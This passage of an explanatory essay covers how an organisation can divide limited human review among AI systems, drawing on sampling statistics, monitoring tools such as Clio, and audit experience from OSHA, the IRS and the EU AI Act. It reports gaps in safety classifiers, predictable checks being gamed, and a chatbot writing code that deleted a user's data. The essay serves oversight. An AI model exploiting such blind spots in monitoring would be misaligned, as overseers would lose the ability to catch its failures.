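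Even the best division prevents less than 8% of the 3,100 units of harm, because reviewers choose cases at random within each stream. Suppose the company adds an automated screen with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate to each stream. The screens would flag about 73 letters, 289 coding actions and 1,089 flagship answers. To prevent the most harm, reviewers should read all the flagged letters and coding actions, then use their remaining 638 reviews on flagged flagship answers. This would prevent about 2,080 units of harm, nearly nine times as much as the best division without screens.

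The flagship now gets almost two-thirds of the reviews, because the company has run out of more valuable flags to review. A famous product can therefore get a large share of the reviews even when the company divides them well. The calculation assumes that the screens work equally well everywhere, which is often untrue for less common languages and uses.

### Can the reviewer do anything about it?

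A list ranked by risk looks like a list of priorities, so it is easy to leave out the chance that review will catch and stop a failure. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested the difference between risk and the value of review on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and there was time to review 144.

Ranking the answers by risk alone put about 142 wrong answers in front of reviewers. Ranking them also by how serious an error was and how easy it was to correct put 144 in front of reviewers. But the evidence supplied with the answers was enough to correct only about 43 of the first group, compared with 102 of the second.

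Despite this gain, the second ranking left more of the serious errors unreviewed. It favoured wrong numbers that a reviewer could correct from a table. The test gave no credit for blocking an answer that the reviewer couldn't correct, though in a pharmacy, withholding a dangerous dose would prevent the harm even if nobody knew the right one. No people took part in the test, so it shows how the ranking works but not how much it would help real reviewers.

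A reviewer's opinion also has no value unless it can improve the decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) compared several ways of choosing cases for human input when only 5% to 50% could receive it. One method predicted how a person would respond and how much that response would improve the decision. It clearly beat choosing the closest calls under some ways of valuing correct and incorrect decisions, but had no consistent advantage under others. Before building such a system, an organisation could check how often its reviewers change a decision. If a doctor signs off rejections in batches without opening the files, sending that doctor riskier claims would achieve little.

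### Measuring failures is a different task

If the company uses all 1,000 reviews on benefits letters, it learns nothing about how often its other systems fail. To measure failures across all three streams, it needs to divide the reviews differently.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a method for this in 1934. Each stream's share of the sample should be proportional to its size multiplied by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcomes vary. If each output is either good or bad and a share *p* is bad, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). To estimate total harm instead of the number of failures, the company also multiplies by the harm per failure.

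| Aim | Flagship | Letters | Coding | Harm prevented along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the number of failures | 643 | 69 | 287 | 42.1 |
| Estimate total harm | 333 | 72 | 595 | 66.2 |

The flagship gets most of the reviews in the first row because it is so large. If the company's estimate of the failure rate is wrong by 0.1 percentage points, its count of failures will be off by 100 for the flagship but only two for the letters. An outsider who learns that 64% of a company's reviews go to its flagship would therefore need to know what the reviews are for before criticising that split.

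Neyman's method gives the most precise estimate for a given number of reviews, but that estimate may still not be very precise. In the example, with 260 failures a day, the typical error would be about 155. The company would have to combine several weeks of samples to get a useful figure. It would also have to allow for the failures that reviewers miss, or it would underestimate the total by a fifth.

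The method is also somewhat circular, because the company needs to know roughly how often each stream fails before it can choose the sample. A small pilot can supply first estimates, and a rough division is often good enough. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a large set of exam questions. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and drew 200 for checking. The estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks, 2.46 when larger groups got proportionally more, and 2.41 under Neyman's method, even though the researchers gave that method information a real auditor wouldn't have.

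Models were often overconfident, but this didn't invalidate the audit, because the researchers used confidence only to sort answers into groups and then chose answers to check at random within each group. An auditor who checked only the answers the model was unsure about would have missed its confident mistakes.

An AI judge saves less human work than one might expect, because people still have to measure the judge's errors. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of a model with a judge. Even under favourable assumptions, only six needed fewer human checks than a direct audit, and none did on a second test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers. But GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that approved every answer would have been right almost as often.

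### Why estimates go wrong where nobody looks

Organisations get most of their failure rates from past reviews. If they then use those rates to choose what to review next, an early mistake can become permanent.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, show how this can happen in a simple model of two neighbourhoods. Each day, software sends an officer to one of them, with odds that depend on how many crimes are recorded in each. Only crimes the officer finds there go into the records that day, and each one makes another visit to the same neighbourhood more likely.

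If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one neighbourhood and an 11% chance in another, the software that assigns patrols eventually sends all of them to the second. If the rates are equal, the final split depends on chance and on the records the software started with, so it doesn't reflect the equal rates. In a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California, one area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, in line with its share of the crime, but ended up with all of them. Reports from residents reduced the distortion but didn't remove it.

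Ensign and colleagues wanted to divide patrols in proportion to crime. Under the expected harm rule, sending every patrol to the area with the 11% rate could be correct if the rates were known and visits stayed equally effective. The more serious problem is that the software's estimate of crime in the other area falls almost to zero. If crime there later tripled, the records would not show it.

The researchers correct for this by giving less weight to discoveries made in places that officers visit more often. AI reviewers can do the same by recording how many cases they checked as well as how many failures they found. If they find nine failures in 900 reviews of one tool and two in 100 reviews of another, the second tool is probably worse even though it had fewer failures, because its failure rate is 2% rather than 1%.

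No correction can help if a tool gets no reviews. This is the main reason for a random floor, a minimum share of review that goes to randomly chosen cases in every stream, however safe the stream looks. In the example, the floor of 50 reviews each for the flagship and the coding agents reduces the harm prevented by about 8%, from 240 units to 220.2.

The floor can soon make up for that loss. Suppose an update raises the coding agents' failure rate from 0.5% to 5%. The 50 random reviews would have an 87% chance of catching at least one failure on the first day, and would catch two on average. If the company then moved the 900 letter reviews to the coding agents, those reviews would prevent 720 units of harm a day instead of 216. Without a floor, the company might not learn of the problem until a customer complained.

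### What zero failures can prove

A floor of 50 reviews often finds no problems, which is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons that if an operation has had no complications in *n* patients, the true complication rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This rule works for samples of more than 30.

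Finding no failures in 50 random reviews is therefore still consistent with a failure rate of 5.8%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of 50 good cases in a row. If reviewers catch only 80% of the failures they see, the true rate could be just over 7%. At the coding agents' normal failure rate of 0.5%, reviewers with that catch rate would find no failures in 50 cases about 82% of the time.

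The evidence builds up if the company keeps its records. After 20 days with no failures found, it has 1,000 clean reviews and can lower the upper limit to 0.3%, or almost 0.4% after allowing for missed failures. The calculation only works if the system hasn't changed, so after a major update the company should give the old reviews much less weight.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that assigning reviewers as if the upper limit were the failure rate is cautious but can backfire. If the company assumed a 6% failure rate for the coding agents after 50 clean reviews, the value of reviewing one action would rise from 0.08 to 0.96. It would then move its reviewers away from the letters, where it has good evidence of a 3% failure rate. A system would appear more dangerous the less anyone had examined it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*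 adds that the pessimism accumulates when people combine several such limits.

A better estimate also uses what the company knows about similar systems. If comparable agents fail about 1% of the time, and the company gives that knowledge as much weight as 100 reviews, then 50 clean reviews lower the estimate to 1 in 150, or about 0.7%. People can dispute the 1% starting figure, but they can at least see it. The upper limit is still useful for deciding whether a system needs more random checks.

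### Cases the screen did not flag

People usually read only the cases that an automated screen flags, so the rest go unexamined. To measure the screen's recall, someone has to review a sample of the unflagged cases too.

By the same arithmetic, if a screen leaves 990,000 outputs a day unflagged and reviewers find nothing wrong in 300 of them, up to 1% of the unflagged outputs, or 9,900 a day, could still be bad. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 is bad, reviewers would need about 30,000 clean reviews.

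A small random sample is therefore a poor way to find the few failures that a good screen misses. If only ten of the 990,000 are bad, reviewers would have to read 99,000 cases to expect to see one. Sampling is much better at revealing that a screen doesn't work for a whole category of cases. If 1% of unflagged answers in Bengali are bad, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The company should draw separate samples for each language or use where it suspects a weakness, and record each group's size so it can combine the results correctly.

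Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues object in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that human review of unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of modern AI systems. Reading a random sample of 300 conversations is practical, even though reading all the traffic is not. The privacy objection is stronger, because nothing suggests that the people sampled have done anything wrong. A company can reduce the intrusion by removing names, asking for consent, or having a different AI model read the sample first.

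Anthropic has used AI readers in this way. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) had a model rate a random sample of conversations with Claude for signs of harmful use, whether or not the company's classifiers had flagged them. The ratings and the classifiers mostly agreed, but the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and questions about the combat strength of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. The comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal errors that the model and the classifiers share.

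### Uses that nobody thought to look for

The expected harm rule can only rank uses that someone has listed. For example, Anthropic left its contractor platforms out of its February risk report. Software that groups similar conversations can help people notice such omissions.

Clio, the Anthropic system that Tamkin and colleagues describe, first has a model summarise each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and uses these to sort the summaries into groups. A model names each group and arranges the groups into broader categories. An analyst can look through the resulting map of topics without reading the conversations. In 2024, processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

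In one of the groups, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and the company banned the network. A reviewer who read a random sample one conversation at a time would probably have approved every one.

Grouping works badly for a single extreme case, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, because it depends on finding many similar conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains that Clio also removes small groups to protect privacy, for example those with fewer than 50 chats. This could easily hide a rare language or an unusual medical use. Anthropic turns this limit off when it uses Clio for safety work, but the results can then identify individual accounts, so only a few authorised staff can see them.

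Sumers and colleagues describe a method that looks for patterns within one user's activity. A model summarises each exchange, and another summary covers hundreds of exchanges together. The combined summary can show, for example, that a user clicked on advertisements thousands of times, which may be fraud even though a single click is harmless. The model also has instructions to report clearly harmful activity that isn't on its list of harms to look for, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't mention. People who checked the summaries against the original exchanges judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to assess harm.

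OpenAI has tried using users' reactions to find problems. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes AI judges that look for conversations in which the user becomes more upset, work out whether ChatGPT caused this, and group the problems they find. In one conversation, ChatGPT responded to ambiguous instructions with spreadsheet code that deleted all the user's data. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in conversations where the user's mood worsened.

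Under the expected harm rule, doubling the failure rate doubles the value of each review if all else is equal. That helps, but a good screen achieves far more. The method also works best when the user can tell that something is wrong. A customer who gets a polite answer that includes a dangerous dose may not notice the error, and may thank the chatbot and leave.

### When people disagree about harm

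Failure rates can be measured, but the harm scores in the example are judgements. Someone has to decide that a bad benefits letter is twice as harmful as a bad flagship answer and half as harmful as a bad coding action. When two reviewers rated the severity of the same AI incidents for MIT, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

Many disagreements about harm scores don't affect the decision. The coding agents would overtake the letters only if their harm score rose from 20 to more than 60, or if the score for letters fell from 10 to below 3.3. Doubling or halving either score alone wouldn't change the ranking, but doubling the score for coding agents and halving the score for letters would reverse it. The company should test a range of plausible scores and spend time on a dispute only when it changes the ranking. In that case, splitting the reviews is a reasonable hedge.

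The company should also ask people who receive benefits letters to help set the scores. An engineer can easily imagine the effects of a deleted database but may not know what a month without rent money does to a family.

### Rare catastrophes

The rule is harder to apply to very rare disasters. Suppose that one coding action in ten million causes ten million units of harm. This adds 0.8 to the value of reviewing a coding action, which is enough to move every reviewer to the coding agents. But nobody can measure such a small probability by sampling, so the assignment of every reviewer would depend on a guess. The added value would be 0.08 if the true probability were one in 100 million, and 8 if it were one in a million.

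Moving the reviewers would also achieve little. If they reviewed 1,000 of 20,000 actions at random and had an 80% chance of noticing the problem, they would stop only 4% of the disasters. A limit on what the agents can do, such as no access to live databases, could prevent nearly all of them and would take no reviewer time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that oversight of interacting agents can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. The company should therefore handle possible catastrophes separately, through built-in limits, targeted tests, and human approval for the few actions that could cause one.

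Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, similarly match the type of oversight to the level of risk. People monitor the results of low-risk systems and step in when something looks wrong. For medium- or high-risk systems, they take part in decisions as the system makes them. The type of oversight affects whether a reviewer can stop a failure in time, but matching it to risk doesn't show how to divide reviewers among systems with the same risk level.

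### Fairness to small groups

The expected harm rule can still give a small group a large share of the reviews. The benefits tool gets all of them, although it produces less than 2% of the company's output. Dividing reviews by traffic is much worse for small groups.

Small groups are most likely to get too little review when an average hides their failure rate. Suppose 1,800 of the letters are in English and 200 are in Welsh, with failure rates of 2% and 12%. The average is still 3%. If the company knows only the average, it will review letters at random and prevent 240 units of harm. If it measures the languages separately, it will review all 200 Welsh letters and then 800 English ones, and prevent 320 units.

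Hiring software provides some evidence for selecting individual decisions for review rather than whole groups. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) scored hiring decisions by how strongly bias appeared to have affected each one, then ranked them. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the candidates whom bias had harmed, while reviewing the same number chosen by group membership, or at random, found only 6%. However, candidates whose harm the score doesn't detect would stay at the bottom of the list. Setting aside some reviews for decisions chosen at random would give these candidates some chance of review.

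The rule also adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. If letters to disabled people were slightly less likely to contain errors than other letters, the company might never review them, even though each error could take away someone's income. Many people would think everyone affected by such a system deserves some chance of having a person check their case. The company can calculate how much more harm that guarantee would allow elsewhere, but the calculation can't settle whether people deserve it.

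### People who adapt to the checks

The example assumes that failure rates stay the same whatever the company reviews. This is roughly true of accidental mistakes but not of deliberate misuse. If fraudsters learned that the company reviewed only benefits letters, they would use the flagship or the coding agents.

In search theory, Lidbetter shows that when an opponent chooses where to hide an object, the best strategy never leaves any box permanently unsearched, because the opponent could hide the object there forever. A company that faces deliberate misuse therefore needs some chance of review everywhere, which is another argument for a random floor.

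The checks should also be hard to predict. Many American air-quality monitors measure soot only once every six days, and the government publishes the dates in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, and more than 7% lower when a county had recently come close to the legal limit. Sites that measured pollution every day showed no such gap. A company that always audits its AI agents on the first Monday of the month could have the same problem if staff run their riskier jobs on other days.

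The company can still announce how likely a check is, as long as nobody can tell which cases it will pick. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses audits of people who might lie to get a benefit. If a false claim gains someone £1,000, and being caught costs them £5,000 in repayment and fines, lying isn't worthwhile if the chance of an audit exceeds 20%. Claims that bring in more money need more audits or larger penalties. In this model, the best audits make the different lies almost equally unattractive, so people can't simply switch to the least risky one.

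If audits deter fraud, reviewers will find very little of it, and a company following the expected harm rule would move them elsewhere. The fraud may then return. Before cutting reviews meant to deter misuse, the company should consider how people would behave without them.

### The case for some attention to salience

One good reason to give prominent systems extra review is that a single correction to a flagship can protect a very large number of users. Suppose each failure reviewers catch leads to a fix that prevents a tenth of the stream's harm the next day. The value of reviewing a flagship answer then rises from 0.004 to 0.044, and the value of reviewing a letter rises from 0.24 to 1.68. The letters still come first, but their advantage falls from 60 times to 38. Fixes that last for months would favour the flagship a little more. The simulated review of hate speech on Twitter also gave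 extra weight to posts with a larger audience, for the same reason.

Public trust is another reason to put more reviewers on the flagship. If a famous medical chatbot makes a shocking mistake, people may stop using it and other tools that would have helped them. The company should include this harm in the score. But the average flagship failure would have to cause 300 units of harm instead of 5 for a flagship review to be as valuable as a letter review in the original example. Someone who wants to put most reviewers on the flagship to protect trust should be able to explain why the harm would be that large.

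Preserving trust can also be a reason to review obscure systems. People lose trust when they discover that an agency sent faulty benefits letters for years and nobody checked. Managers may underestimate this risk because a scandal about a famous product is easier to imagine.

Prominent events can also coincide with real uncertainty. Anthropic used Clio to look for unexpected problems after releasing a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, and also in the months before that year's US elections. In both cases the company knew less than usual about what people would do with its models, and misuse could have done more damage. The election searches found many harmless uses and some accounts that broke the rules, mostly by producing ordinary campaign material. Extra review made sense even though it found no major plot, but there was less reason to continue it after the elections.

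News stories and complaints can be useful evidence too. If customers post videos of an assistant giving dangerous advice, the company should raise its estimate of the failure rate, just as it would after finding failures in a random sample. It should also remember that people are much more likely to post about a famous assistant than about a benefits letter.

A company that wants to reserve some review for prominent cases can calculate how much less harm its reviewers would prevent. In the example without screens, moving 100 reviews from the letters to the flagship prevents 23.6 fewer units of harm a day, about a tenth of the most the reviewers could prevent. Managers can then decide whether the gain in public trust justifies the additional harm.

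## What has happened where inspectors targeted by risk?

Workplace inspectors, tax agencies and health departments had to ration their checks long before chatbots were in use. Some also inspected a share of cases at random, so researchers can estimate how much their targeting achieved and how much better it could have been. The results support sending inspectors where they can prevent the most harm, but an agency can also be very efficient at pursuing the wrong goal.

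### Workplace injuries

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

It is hard to tell how many injuries an inspection prevents, because inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces. If injuries then fall, the inspection may have helped, or the workplace may have had an unusually bad year beforehand. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) avoided this problem by studying an OSHA programme that allocated some inspections at random. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. These figures imply that a typical workplace in the study would otherwise have had about 27 serious injuries in that time, so they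 are weak evidence about workplaces with few injuries, such as offices.

The researchers then used machine learning to work out which workplaces OSHA should have inspected. OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries as it did by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would avert the most. Choosing those with the most expected injuries could have been nearly as effective.

Ranking workplaces by averted injuries is close to the expected harm rule, because it counts only the harm an inspection can prevent. Ranking by risk alone would work just as well if inspections cut injuries by the same percentage everywhere. A 9% cut prevents 4.5 injuries at a site with 50 expected injuries and 0.9 at a site with ten, so both methods would put the same site first. But in the test by Park and colleagues, ranking AI answers by risk alone sent reviewers many errors they couldn't correct.

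These gains are estimates of what OSHA could have achieved, and real inspectors might not follow the list. Targeting also works less well if employers misreport injuries. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that targeting by injury rate alone leads inspectors to many firms that fully comply with the rules. Such targeting also misses firms that underreport injuries and firms whose dangerous conditions have not yet hurt anyone.

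### What should a tax audit look for?

Most audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, target returns that look suspicious. The IRS also examines a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, almost line by line, to learn how much tax people fail to report.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used both kinds to study differences by race. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from names and neighbourhoods, and checked the estimates against North Carolina voter records, which list people's self-reported race. Across 148 million returns for 2014, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The range comes from two methods, one of which probably understates the gap while the other overstates it.

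The researchers could find this gap in ordinary audit records, but they needed random audits to test whether differences in unreported tax could explain it. The IRS learns how much tax someone failed to report only by auditing them, so data from targeted audits reflect any biases in the targeting. Nearly 72,000 random audits gave the researchers data on taxpayers in general.

Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements the pay of low- and middle-income workers. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants with similar amounts of unreported tax. Software selected most of these audits, and race was not one of its inputs.

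To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues simulated different ways of choosing which claimants to audit. They kept the overall audit rate at the actual 1.45% and changed what the audits were meant to detect.

| Target of the simulated audits | Audit rate for Black claimants | Audit rate for other claimants | Average unreported tax per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unreported tax, if known exactly | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
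| All unreported tax, as predicted by a model | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Overclaimed credits, if known exactly | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Overclaimed credits, as predicted by a model | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

The IRS actually audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of others, close to the rates in the last row. Its main programme for auditing claimants did look for overclaimed credits.

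Mistakes about which children qualify for the credits were more common among Black claimants. But the largest sums came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credits, and who were disproportionately not Black. An audit programme that looks for overclaimed credits gives these people too little priority, because the value of a credit is capped and the amount of hidden income is not.

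Prediction errors also widened the gap. When the simulation targeted overclaimed credits, the gap in audit rates was 1.08 percentage points with exact knowledge of those credits and 1.75 with a model's predictions. Missing data may have contributed, since the birth certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack information about the father.

The high audit rate for this credit is partly the result of politics. It dates from a 1997 deal between House Republicans and the Clinton administration, although Congress doesn't require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax. Cost is another likely reason, since auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants.

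Based on these figures, the IRS would find about $4,200 more and spend about $310 more per audit if it kept the same number of audits but targeted all unreported tax. With a fixed budget, it would have to do far fewer audits. But the cheap audits may achieve less than they appear to, because most are done by mail, and a taxpayer who doesn't reply generally loses the credit, even if they were entitled to it.

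In September 2023, IRS commissioner Danny Werfel wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency would substantially cut mail audits focused on this credit and other refundable credits, starting in fiscal year 2024. He also announced changes to how the agency selects claimants for audit. Separately, the IRS said it would study whether it could audit more business income by mail, which would make those audits cheaper. No later measurement of the racial gap appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell how far these changes have narrowed it.

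### Finding unpaid tax while measuring it

Random audits provide reliable estimates of unpaid tax, but they use staff time and burden many people who have done nothing wrong. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to see whether one set of audits could both find unpaid tax and estimate the total.

Adaptive bin sampling uses a model to predict how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find. It groups the returns by predicted amount and selects more from the high groups, but every return has some chance of selection. When estimating total unpaid tax, it gives more weight to returns that were unlikely to be selected. For example, a return with a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten returns.

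The researchers tested several methods on random audits from 2006 to 2014, treating the audited returns as the whole population. Each method could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and the researchers repeated the test 20 times.

| How the method chooses returns | Unpaid tax found | Average error in the estimate | Spread between repeats | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
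| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8 points | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, with 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5 points | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0 points | 37.6% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7 points | 53.1% |

Choosing a tenth of the audits at random cut the average error from 16.4% to 6.1%. The unpaid tax found fell by only about 5%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence for choosing at least a minimum share of inspections at random.

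Adaptive bin sampling almost eliminated the average error, but a single estimate could easily be 30% too high or too low. An agency that publishes official figures may accept this because the errors tend to cancel out over many years. A company that needs a good estimate this month would probably do better with a model and a minimum level of random sampling.

Henderson and colleagues reported that the IRS was using this and related research to improve how it selects audits.

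### Can customers' reviews guide inspectors?

Health departments can also use online customer reviews. In Boston, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) compared three ways of choosing restaurants for hygiene inspections: inspectors' own judgement, a ranking by average number of past violations, and a model that combined past inspections with Yelp reviews. The model did slightly better than the ranking, and both did far better than the inspectors' judgement, so most of the improvement was available without reviews.

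Reviews can also bring customers' prejudices into public enforcement. Altenburger and Ho (2019) showed in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement* that using consumer data to target inspections can disproportionately harm Asian restaurants. Ho warns elsewhere that such targeting would move inspections away from minority and immigrant areas. Both problems could occur together, with some owners facing too many inspections while diners in other neighbourhoods get too little protection.

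*Consumer Reviews and Regulation* (2024), a study of New York restaurants, found that reviews were informative about the kinds of hygiene that diners experience directly but revealed little about the rest. A diner may notice a dirty table but can't tell whether the fridge is too warm. Complaints about AI systems are probably also poor evidence of problems that users don't experience directly.

### Oversight by fixed class

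These agencies estimated which cases most needed attention. The EU AI Act relies more on fixed classes, with stricter duties for "high-risk" systems and for the most powerful general-purpose models.

A list of sensitive uses defines one group of high-risk systems, in areas such as education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and border management. The other group is AI that is a safety component of a product already covered by EU safety law, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an outside assessment.

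The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for both groups. The duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for products on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to assess systems. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement has only given the EU more time.

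A system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could keep using a hiring tool launched in November 2027 without meeting the new duties, while an identical tool launched a month later would have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk if training it takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities don't present such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold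 as posing a systemic risk.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before these powers began.

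### Fixed classes or estimated risk?

Fixed classes are more predictable than risk scores. A company that plans to build hiring software can look up its duties before writing any code, whereas a risk score may change whenever the regulator gets new data. Members of the European Parliament also chose fixed dates for the delayed duties to make them predictable, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. But fixed rules become less predictable when lawmakers postpone them or companies expect a threshold to change.

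Applying classes also takes a regulator much less work than predicting harm, because it only has to check a description or a computing total. Classes can burden companies, though, since a harmless system in a listed class may face many of the same duties as a dangerous one. Estimating risk puts more of the burden on the regulator, which needs inspection records, analysts and random checks.

Companies can game either approach. Under the amended Act, whether a component has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider gives it. Functions meant only for convenience or performance don't count, so a provider could be tempted to describe a safety feature as a convenience. Providers can also decide that their own systems don't pose a significant risk, even when the use is on the list, much as US agencies decide which of their own uses are high-impact. Providers must document the assessment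 and register the system, and authorities can ask to see their reasoning.

When inspections depend on estimated risk, companies have a reason to make their risk look low, for example by underreporting injuries. The IRS keeps the details of its selection methods secret to make this harder. But secrecy also makes bias harder for outsiders to discover. Elzayn and colleagues needed access to confidential tax data to explain the racial gap.

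Fixed classes work least well for cases just below the threshold. A model trained with 0.99 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside the presumption, though it may be as dangerous as one trained with 1.01 × 10²⁵, which falls inside. The European Commission acknowledges that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks, for example because of how many people they reach or the software built around them.

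Technical progress makes this problem worse. Suppose training methods became three times as efficient every year. After three years, a developer would need less than 4% of the computation to match a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train, so the new model would fall far below the threshold.

Growing budgets push many ordinary models above the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies. A higher threshold would help the Commission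 concentrate on the most advanced models but leave a larger number of capable models below it.

A risk score has no sharp cutoff, but the lowest-ranked cases may get no inspections unless the regulator reserves some inspections for cases chosen at random.

Regulators can combine the two approaches. OSHA has legal authority over 8 million workplaces and chooses which ones to visit. The EU could likewise use its classes to decide who must keep records and cooperate with inspectors, and estimated risk to decide whom to inspect first. With 36 evaluators and dozens of models, the Commission will need some way to rank the models.

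### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI oversight is probably to check some cases at random. Random checks made it possible to measure how many injuries an inspection prevents, explain an unfair pattern of audits and correct estimates of unpaid tax. They should also be easier for an AI company than for a tax agency, because a company that keeps logs can randomly sample thousands of outputs within minutes.

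The tax audits also suggest that choosing what to predict can matter more than predicting it accurately. An automated screen trained to find rude answers may become extremely good at it and still miss polite answers that cause far more harm. Before improving a screen, a company should check whether it looks for the cases that do the most damage.

Boston's results suggest starting with a simple ranking by past failures. This is harder with AI, because a new system has no history and an update may change how an older one behaves. Johnson and colleagues could measure the effects of an inspection over five years, but an AI company may replace a model several times in that period.

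AI failures can also be correlated in a way that restaurant violations usually aren't. A broken fridge probably affects only one kitchen, but if a model misreads a common medicine label, every pharmacy that uses it may give the same wrong advice. Correcting the model can then remove the fault everywhere, so an AI inspection may prevent far more harm than a factory inspection.

Correlated results also make a clean record less reassuring. Suppose a regulator reviews 300 outputs, 100 from each of three models. If results from the same model have a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 reviews provide about as much information about AI systems in general as 28 independent ones. Checking more pharmacies that use the same model would add little, so the regulator would learn more by including more models.

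The greatest obstacle is that outsiders have very little random audit data on AI systems. Most public evidence comes from news reports, tests that researchers designed, and records that companies chose to search. A regulator could require large developers and deployers to review a random sample every year and to let inspectors recheck part of it. The IRS randomly samples about 15,000 tax returns a year. Reviewing that many outputs at ten minutes each would take a company 2,500 hours, or about a year's work for two reviewers.
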